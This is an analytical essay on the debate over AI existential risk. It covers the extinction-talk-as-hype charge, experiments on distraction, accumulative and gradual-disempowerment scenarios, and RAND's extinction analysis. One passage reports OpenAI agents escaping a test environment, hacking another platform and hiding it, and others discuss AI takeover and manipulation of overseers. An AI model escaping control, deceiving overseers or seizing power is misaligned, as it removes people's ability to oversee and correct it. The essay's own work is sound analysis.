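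### The record to December 2026

Twenty months can't confirm or refute a forecast about decades, but they are long enough to test parts of the reasoning. The evidence about products is the hardest to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

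The index uses actual jobs, so it avoids the weakness of the bar exam. It also provides direct evidence on the claim that capable models take a long time to become reliable products. For work done entirely on a computer, much of the gap between capability and reliability closed in about a year. But the best agent still failed most of the projects, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all.

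AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently using only addition and multiplication. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in his field so far. This counts against the claim that few intellectual tasks resemble chess. It also weakens Pinker's reply to Aaronson that science depends on knowing where to search, not on raw speed, because the models evidently search well. But the limits that Narayanan, Kapoor and Pinker describe apply least to mathematics, because mathematicians need no laboratory, customers or regulator, and a computer can check their proofs.

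The economic figures fit the theory much better. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent if the accompanying stock market boom is included. Most of that comes from spending on AI rather than from using it. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large", which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if most organisations had barely begun to adapt.

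American employment figures also support Narayanan and Kapoor's rejection of warnings about imminent mass unemployment among office workers. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs.

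The count is rough at best, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and it leaves out people they decided not to hire. Goldman does see AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 list of systemic risks includes job losses like these, which are confined to particular occupations.

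None of this shows that AI is safe. According to the guide, the economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other, as the journalist Derek Thompson did. Replying to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan still preferred strengthening society's defences to restricting AI, but acknowledged that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A misaligned AI system could likewise escape from the company that built it before any customer had used it. The decisive events in *AI 2027* also take place inside AI companies, so low unemployment in 2026 is compatible with both forecasts.

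A better test is whether AI begins to improve itself rapidly. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that researchers were "nowhere close" to this, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Their emphasis has since changed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break such as self-improvement, which he told AI researchers to take seriously. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation that will study the prospects of self-improvement, among other things. If OpenAI automates AI research as soon as it thinks it might, this will test whether outside obstacles slow AI down as much as Narayanan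 and Kapoor expect, long before the decades in their forecast have passed.

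## The charge that extinction talk serves the industry and hides present harm

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Other critics go further and argue that talk of extinction is harmful. They make three charges, often together: that nobody can test the claim that AI could end the human species, that the claim flatters and enriches the companies that make it, and that it draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. Each charge could be true without the others. For instance, a warning about a real danger could still be good for business, and a far-fetched warning might distract nobody.

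All three charges were circulating within weeks of the one-sentence statement of May 2023. That June, *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). The fullest early version was *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* in Noema magazine, in which three Montreal researchers and a Google vice-president (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) argued against making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

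### Whether anyone can test the claim

Richards and colleagues concede that extinction by a superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility". But they think it so unlikely that prioritizing it resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, if it exists, is infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so this reasoning would justify dropping everything else to avoid even a tiny chance of disaster.

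The comparison works only if the probability of extinction is tiny, and the case for worrying doesn't depend on the loss being infinite. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Few governments would ignore that risk if they trusted the estimate.

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp work at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they accuse people who calculate the risk of extinction from AI of "false precision". Anyone can measure how often a coin lands heads by tossing it repeatedly, but a probability of extinction is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Müller and Spielkamp are right, but low estimates are personal judgements too, including the claim by Richards and colleagues that extinction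 is "extremely unlikely".

Richards and colleagues also expect plenty of warning. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and would continue to until mines, factories, shipping and power stations all ran themselves. Each step towards that point would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that checkpoints are much more useful before a superintelligence exists than afterwards, when it might manipulate people into giving it what it needs. Checkpoints also help only if somebody stops at them, and Coxon left Anthropic because he thought competition was preventing AI companies from stopping.

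In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British socialist writer Richard Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He says researchers talk as if it had goals because this helps them predict what it will do, but then treat these imagined goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. But Russell's coffee-fetching robot has no wish to survive either, and a reliable tendency to prevent shutdown would be just as dangerous as a conscious wish. Seymour accepts that attributing goals to a model helps predict its behavior in the situations researchers have tested, but whether this also works in new situations is an open question.

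Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined what scholars take for granted when they write about existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and read 81 papers on the subject. Most treated AI as an independent agent that simply keeps getting more capable, and hardly any discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that this would require. Many discussed consciousness or sentience, often assuming that machines would acquire it as their performance improved. Precise probabilities were also common. One paper estimated that a certain type of AI system could cut the risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment to about 0.05 per cent.

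These are serious weaknesses in the literature, but they weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less, because it doesn't assume a conscious machine. The review also leaves out books and blogs, where, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, much of the debate takes place. They write that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are, and then conclude that policymakers should treat them as "wishful worries" rather than priorities. Showing that many papers argue badly isn't enough to support that conclusion.

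El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, instead compares each step of the argument with the evidence. By November 2025, El Louadi had found no case of sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or uncontrollable lethal misalignment, and argued that this should make people more sceptical. That is reasonable, but it means the extinction claim is partly testable after all, because if the absence of these things counts against it, their appearance has to count in its favour.

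Part of that record is out of date. Leigh Phillips's Jacobin article *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply to critics such as Seymour, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, worked together to hack another company's platform, and tried to hide what they had done. The incident is hard to reconcile with El Louadi's claim that current models show no autonomous agency, though it did not involve self-improvement or endanger human survival.

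### Who gains from the warning

Seymour bases his charge about motives on "criti-hype", the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A machine that could kill everyone sounds worth enormous investment. The danger also gives a company a reason to build the machine before somebody less careful does, which is how Musk justified founding OpenAI. On X, Seymour had dismissed the warnings as a "PR game", but in his article he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. This makes his argument stronger, because a sincere warning can help sell a product as effectively as a cynical one.

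In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report which warns that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and says Ford can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The analogy captures how strangely the AI companies are behaving. But a carmaker that published such a report would expect regulators to order a recall, so the analogy supports regulation better than it supports the theory that warnings of doom help sell AI.

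In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, gives a more detailed account of how the warnings might help the industry. The account begins with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. According to Kayser-Bril, AI companies have found a new method, which is to point to a future danger so great that present harms look small, and so technical that only the companies seem able to manage it.

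The evidence for this charge is mostly about timing. A 2021 European Commission document on AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the May statement's warning about extinction. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned this in secret, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked. That is possible, but a politician who wanted lighter rules for economic reasons might have done the same without hearing about extinction.

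In California, fear of catastrophe led to a stricter proposal. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the May statement, helped draft a bill that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought it might burden those companies.

Müller and Spielkamp argue that worrying about extinction costs a company nothing in the short term. Either AI remains controllable and the profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. A ruling against a discriminatory product, by contrast, costs money now. This explains well why executives might prefer to talk about extinction, but it no longer applies once somebody proposes to act on the warning. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced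 AI research until the United States has new safety rules. Such a law would be very expensive for the leading companies. A speaker's policy demands are therefore better evidence of motive than the warning itself. A company that predicts disaster and asks for voluntary rules deserves more suspicion than a campaigner who asks for a ban.

Many people who warn of extinction have no AI product to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw the technology, and Bostrom first gave the warning before OpenAI existed. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. People who give the warning still have reputations to protect, and some depend on donors with strong views. Müller and Spielkamp point out that a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later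 became one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI. The placement shows that the movement had access to power, but not what the adviser recommended or whether Heinrich neglected present harms as a result.

Technology companies can also profit from the opposite message. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a Google vice-president. Swoboda and colleagues note that Nick Clegg complained about "futuristic" predictions while he ran global affairs at Meta. If a commercial interest were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit theirs too. Motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they can't show whether it is true. A drug company, for example, profits from telling people that a disease is deadly, and the disease may still be deadly.

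### Who counts as an expert

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the numbers matter less than who gets to frame the debate. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so interviewers don't know how to question them. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god."

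Ball quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who has lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Bender helped popularise the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a program that strings words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe existential risk as a scam. They also object to politicians who give the idea a platform. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), an episode of their podcast, is about Sanders's "descent into doomerism" after he hosted a panel that included Max Tegmark.

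Bender is right that training language models doesn't make someone an authority on pandemics, governments or how people survive disasters. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects Coxon's prediction but thinks Coxon is well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. Journalists could report the belief on Coxon's authority and ask other specialists whether it is correct. But linguists have no special authority on extinction either. AI's recent mathematical proofs also make the description of language models as parrots harder to defend.

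### An experiment with 10,800 people

The third charge is that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. Richards and colleagues say this could happen because governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to pay attention to whatever those around them are discussing. They fear that mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects on workers will be neglected. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, likewise warns that people who believe the predictions of doom may overlook the risk of economic or social upheaval.

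In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to look for a convenient result afterwards.

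One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated outcomes such as existential risks and immediate harms on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

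The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on the rating scale. The p-value, in brackets, is adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. It is roughly the chance of seeing an effect this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
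| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, although the rise of 0.31 on a ten-point version of that question in Study 3 was not statistically clear (0.25). They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. That concern fell by 0.42 in Study 2, but the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in Study 3. The effect in Study 3, estimated from the published figures, could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is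 unlikely. However, Study 3 included only Americans, so it does not rule out a different reaction among the British participants in Study 2.

Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. Strangely, they rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. Either many of them did not take the existential outcomes literally, or they used the scale loosely.

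*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from this experiment that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Reading five headlines is very different from living through months of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas legislators have limited time and must choose which bills to work on. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, says that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle the effects on funding, regulation and institutional agendas.

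### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

The evidence on legislators consists of a few cases, and most count against the charge. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in the same year that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. In Britain, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The British government's first AI Safety Summit did concentrate on existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think that was natural for an international meeting. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling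 for a pause, so they aren't neutral either. Nobody can observe what these governments would have done without the extinction debate.

Funders have put large sums into preventing future disasters. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy alone has directed $336 million to alignment-focused safety research. But they offer no evidence that any of this money would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms, as it must for the funding to count as a diversion. Donors who care about present harms continued their support in 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million on such work.

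There is less evidence about newsrooms. Coxon's warning received enormous coverage, but articles about present harms followed within days. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argued that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. That would be a direct harm, not just a distraction, though ordinary advertising could cause it as easily as talk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public communication about AI, found that messages about extinction had not mobilised the public in a lasting way, while nearer issues such as jobs and mental health raised more concern. They wrote before the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed this.

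Specialists still seem to think about dangers other than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three kinds of AI risk worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. No single risk dominated. About 27 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24 per cent the centralisation of power, and 22 per cent disinformation. The short period probably favours nearer dangers, and a single survey can't show whether opinions have shifted.

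The two sets of concerns can still conflict over particular policies, so a regulator who took both seriously would have to choose. Richards and colleagues give the example of restricting the open release of AI models, which might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread beyond human control but could also make AI less transparent and protect the largest companies from competition. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off in training data, where removing biased material might help people now but do little to prevent extinction.

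## The case that slow institutional decline could become an existential catastrophe

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his fears about AI differed from those of Timnit Gebru, who studies bias in AI systems, because hers were not "existentially serious". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects that division in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), arguing that harms like the ones Gebru studies could build up until civilisation breaks down for good. On this view, protecting the species requires protecting the social order, because institutions keep humanity in charge of its future. If they stopped working permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's and Ord's sense, even if no AI system ever tried to take over.

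### Decisive and accumulative risk

In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", one abrupt event, normally the arrival of a misaligned superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, where individual emissions seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

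A small shock can trigger a collapse. When a power station fails, its load moves to other stations. A grid with spare capacity can carry the extra load, but a strained one may fail station by station. In the same way, a shock that a healthy society would absorb could bring down one that had used up its reserves. Someone investigating afterwards might find no cause big enough to explain the collapse.

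In the accumulative case, the damage also comes from many separate AI systems, rather than from one superintelligence that could reach every part of society. Each system harms one area, such as a financial market or an election, and the harm then spreads to connected areas. None of these systems has to be very intelligent, so Pinker's doubts about superintelligence don't count against the argument.

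### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In her story, by 2040 almost everyone relies on AI assistants, which can also feed people propaganda and adjust it to their reactions. Fakes are so common that people can't tell which documents are real. Criminals break into networked fridges and mirrors to steal identities, and use large numbers of hacked devices to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent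 of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with rival currencies and technologies.

Each of these problems makes others worse. People who know they are being watched say less, so fewer object when an AI system profiles them unfairly. When citizens do resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it. Companies that have grown rich from automation use their influence to block the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Kasirzadeh leaves some links implicit. For instance, millions of people who have lost their jobs are a ready audience for propaganda, and a public that can't agree on facts is unlikely to agree on new security rules for household devices.

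Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. After years of faked news, they are unwilling to believe official announcements, so order is harder to restore. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making serious mistakes as conditions change. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

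The scenario explains well why a recovery might be slow, but it is much weaker on why there would be none. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. Those connections could spread a breakdown to every country, and Covid-19 did disrupt economies everywhere within months. But states survived it and trade revived, and close connections don't explain why the survivors of a breakdown could never rebuild.

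Kasirzadeh sees "no inherent reason" to think accumulative catastrophe less plausible than the decisive kind. That may be right, but it is little help in judging how likely either is. She acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to measure the thresholds her theory depends on, and she wants researchers to simulate how the harms interact. Until they do, the perfect storm scenario shows that the process is conceivable and gives regulators some links between harms to watch.

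### Economies, cultures and states that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a scenario in which the electricity stays on, the economy may boom, and nothing has to collapse. The paper starts from the idea that large social systems serve people partly because they depend on people. It then examines what would happen to three of those systems if AI could do everything people now do for them.

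Employers pay people because they need their labour. If AI replaces workers and then managers, people lose their wages, and most also lose their say in what companies produce.

Culture also depends on people, who have had to create it, pass it on and stay alive while doing so. An ideology that left its followers unable to work or raise children put them at a disadvantage against their neighbours. If machines do the work, a society could adopt such an ideology and still prosper. AI would also produce most of the stories and arguments that shape what people want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes one way this could start. Teams of people and AI might produce work that departs from human values but still displace purely human work because the teams are more efficient.

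Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, worry about governments that no longer need their citizens. Politicians might first ask AI systems for advice on legislation, then let the systems draft it, and eventually let them administer it. The result could be a very effective bureaucracy in which citizens have no part. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that this doesn't require ill will toward people. Once AI sets the pace, human deliberation looks like a serious bottleneck, which a well-run institution would remove.

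Losses in one system spread to the others. People with less money have less influence over politics and the media. Voters in a culture that admires AI are more willing to give it public offices, and a government run by AI has little reason to protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. They would call this an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would be permanently disempowered. Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences notes in *Why do we need social singularity?*, his critique of their paper and Kasirzadeh's, that in their more extreme version they compare people to "cattle in an industrial farm".

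### One country, step by step

A hypothetical democracy raises $100 billion a year in taxes. Workers provide $75 billion through taxes on their wages and spending, AI companies provide $5 billion, and the rest comes from other sources. Over twenty years, AI takes over most jobs. The government still raises $100 billion, but $20 billion now comes from workers and $65 billion from AI companies. A year-long general strike would now cost the treasury $20 billion instead of $75 billion, while the AI companies moving abroad would cost it $65 billion instead of $5 billion. Ministers would therefore worry more about the companies than about the workers, even if they had never taken a bribe.

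In one scenario, a government replaces its benefits officers and tax inspectors with AI systems because the systems are faster and make fewer mistakes. It then replaces the people who draft its laws. The companies that supply these systems also sell the AI assistants that give people most of their news. Citizens get used to good service, and they come to see a party that wants human officials back as eccentric.

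Eventually a candidate wins an election by promising to restore human control. She learns that switching off the benefits system would stop next month's pensions, and that the officials who used to calculate them have retired. The AI companies hint that they might leave. Her generals tell her that the country's defences depend on AI and that its rivals won't give theirs up. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this dependence "irreversible entanglement" and compares it to a power grid that a country can't shut off without immense harm. She postpones the reform. Nobody has disobeyed her or cancelled an election, and each decision that led here was sensible at the time.

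This country has not yet reached permanent disempowerment by Sienicki and Sienicki's test, because people could still take their authority back. The new leader has the right to decide and a working parliament. She lacks trained people, but she could train some within ten years if voters kept supporting her. Her defeat becomes permanent only if every later government also fails. The cultural part of the argument matters so much because reform would become impossible if voters no longer wanted it, whereas lost skills and revenue only make it harder.

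### Would anyone still be in charge?

The owners of the AI companies do very well in this example. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, centres his criticism on this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people, in which case humanity as a whole isn't disempowered.

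When wages disappear, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners are human. They could have AI systems invest for them, and if AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent. Davidson also does not see why the leaders of the United States, China and a few companies would compete until they had all lost control, when honest AI advisers could warn them and help them strike a deal. Because the decline would be slow, people would also have time to respond as problems appear. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

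Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power can become an empty title. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval forerunners collected customs that the king could largely set and spend, but today's king can't set taxes or decide how they are spent. Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people control a state or a large corporation, because the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation. An AI system loyal to the organisation might therefore leave its leaders with nothing to do except give formal approval. Wealth doesn't protect people from influence either. Kulveit says Musk's opinions are sometimes shaped by anonymous accounts whose owners in India and Pakistan have less than a ten-millionth of his money.

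Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. The royal example is therefore a poor case of painless decline, but it still shows that a ruler's descendants can keep the palace and the title for centuries after losing power, which is what Kulveit's argument requires.

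Similarly, Davidson's rich owners stay rich only while a state enforces their property rights. A commenter added that someone who can work will survive the theft of their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension may not. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Some lawyers would also let AI systems own more of the property. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp, and accepts that successful A-corps might leave AI in control of much of the economy. Its remedy is taxation, which again depends on a state that still responds to people.

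One of Kulveit's co-authors could easily see how even the leaders might lose control. They might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover, and others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. The co-author also complained that Davidson had overlooked how losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Davidson replied that if all three serve people fairly well today, they might equally help one another stay that way. A prosperous public could elect a government that protects its income, and buy films and newspapers that reflect its values. He accepted that culture might still shift towards handing power to AI, but thought ordinary economic competition would drive the shift. If he is right, links between the three systems would spread the damage but not determine its direction.

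Davidson's argument is persuasive about the early stages, when a gradual loss of influence would probably look like growing inequality. It is less persuasive about what happens over several generations, because it depends on owners continuing to understand and direct systems far more capable than they are.

### The people missing from the scenarios

Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit leave out society's reactions. He writes that their scenarios contain feedback that makes risks worse but none that slows them down. People appear as "relatively static onlookers" while their society slides towards disaster.

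Jedlička doubts that they would stay so calm, given how workers have reacted to new machines in the past. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who want to stop it.

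He also expects countries to diverge, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and social security, which may soften the loss of jobs. China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it. In the United States, AI companies have more influence over legislators.

Customers who believe that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A prediction about AI might have the opposite effect and not come true, because enough people believe it and act to prevent it. Jedlička calls this kind of reaction a "social singularity", a social upheaval in which people respond so strongly to the expected arrival of superintelligence that they redirect AI's development before it arrives.

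His charge about feedback is not entirely fair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and she asks when corrective feedback would stop being able to contain the damage. In her account, citizens resist surveillance and people riot after the blackout, but their resistance always fails and makes matters worse each time. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička acknowledges, discuss revolution briefly and assume that AI-assisted security forces would prevent it. A better complaint would be that both papers mention opposition and then assume it fails.

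Whether it would fail depends on timing. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI because studios still needed writers. Gradual disempowerment takes away this leverage, so a strike that works in 2030 might achieve nothing in 2050. Jedlička himself says that the direct effect of revolts like the Luddites' was often short-lived. His argument gives good reason to expect people to fight while they still have bargaining power, but much less reason to expect them to win later.

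Differences between countries are a more lasting obstacle to permanent disempowerment. A country that kept its human officials would show others that it could be done. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a slower country would fall behind and have to follow. That is plausible for armies and export industries, but a country could afford to keep people in charge of its schools and courts.

Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment even with resistance, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. A failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades. Open conflict could also cause the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, in which riots and wars bring down weakened societies.

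### How far the argument reaches

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that may be irreversible, with survivors. The engineered pathogens and wars in it could kill far more people, but she doesn't describe either leading to extinction. Accumulative risk is more convincing as a reason governments might fail to contain a pandemic than as a separate way for everyone to die.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could be permanently disempowered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects AI to control an ever larger share of the world's real resources, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive this for long.

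People's share of the economy can fall while the amount they receive grows. Suppose the economy grows by 10 per cent a year while people's share of it, initially 100 per cent, shrinks by 5 per cent a year. What they receive then grows by 4.5 per cent a year (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). After fifty years they have only about 8 per cent of the economy, but their total income is nine times what it was. Farmland is different because the amount of land on Earth is fixed. If people's share of it shrank at the same rate, they would be left with 8 per cent of today's fields, enough at present yields to feed roughly 600 million people. Billions would starve unless farming became far more productive, but humanity would die out only if the share kept falling almost to nothing.

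Davidson tried to construct such a story and found it hard to believe that people wouldn't see the danger and try to stop it. He could make it work only with many decades of cultural change, during which people either refused to believe they were going to die or came to see AI as a worthier successor.

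## Whether losing control of AI would kill everyone

The people in Davidson's story can still see a disaster coming and try to prevent it. After an AI takeover, they could no longer prevent anything, but they might live for a long time. To end the human species, the AI systems in charge would have to be able to kill everyone, including people on remote islands. They would also need a reason to do so, or would have to do it as a side effect of something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. Some researchers who take the possibility of a takeover just as seriously think many people would probably survive.

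### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy in the cold war, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. The three started out as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

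RAND's researchers examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate alteration of the climate. They found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. A Lancet study from October 2026 seems to disagree. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the study names malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, though unlikely ones. But the harm the study describes is "an apocalypse on humanity", and RAND's researchers also expect a nuclear war to be apocalyptic, though they think some people would survive.

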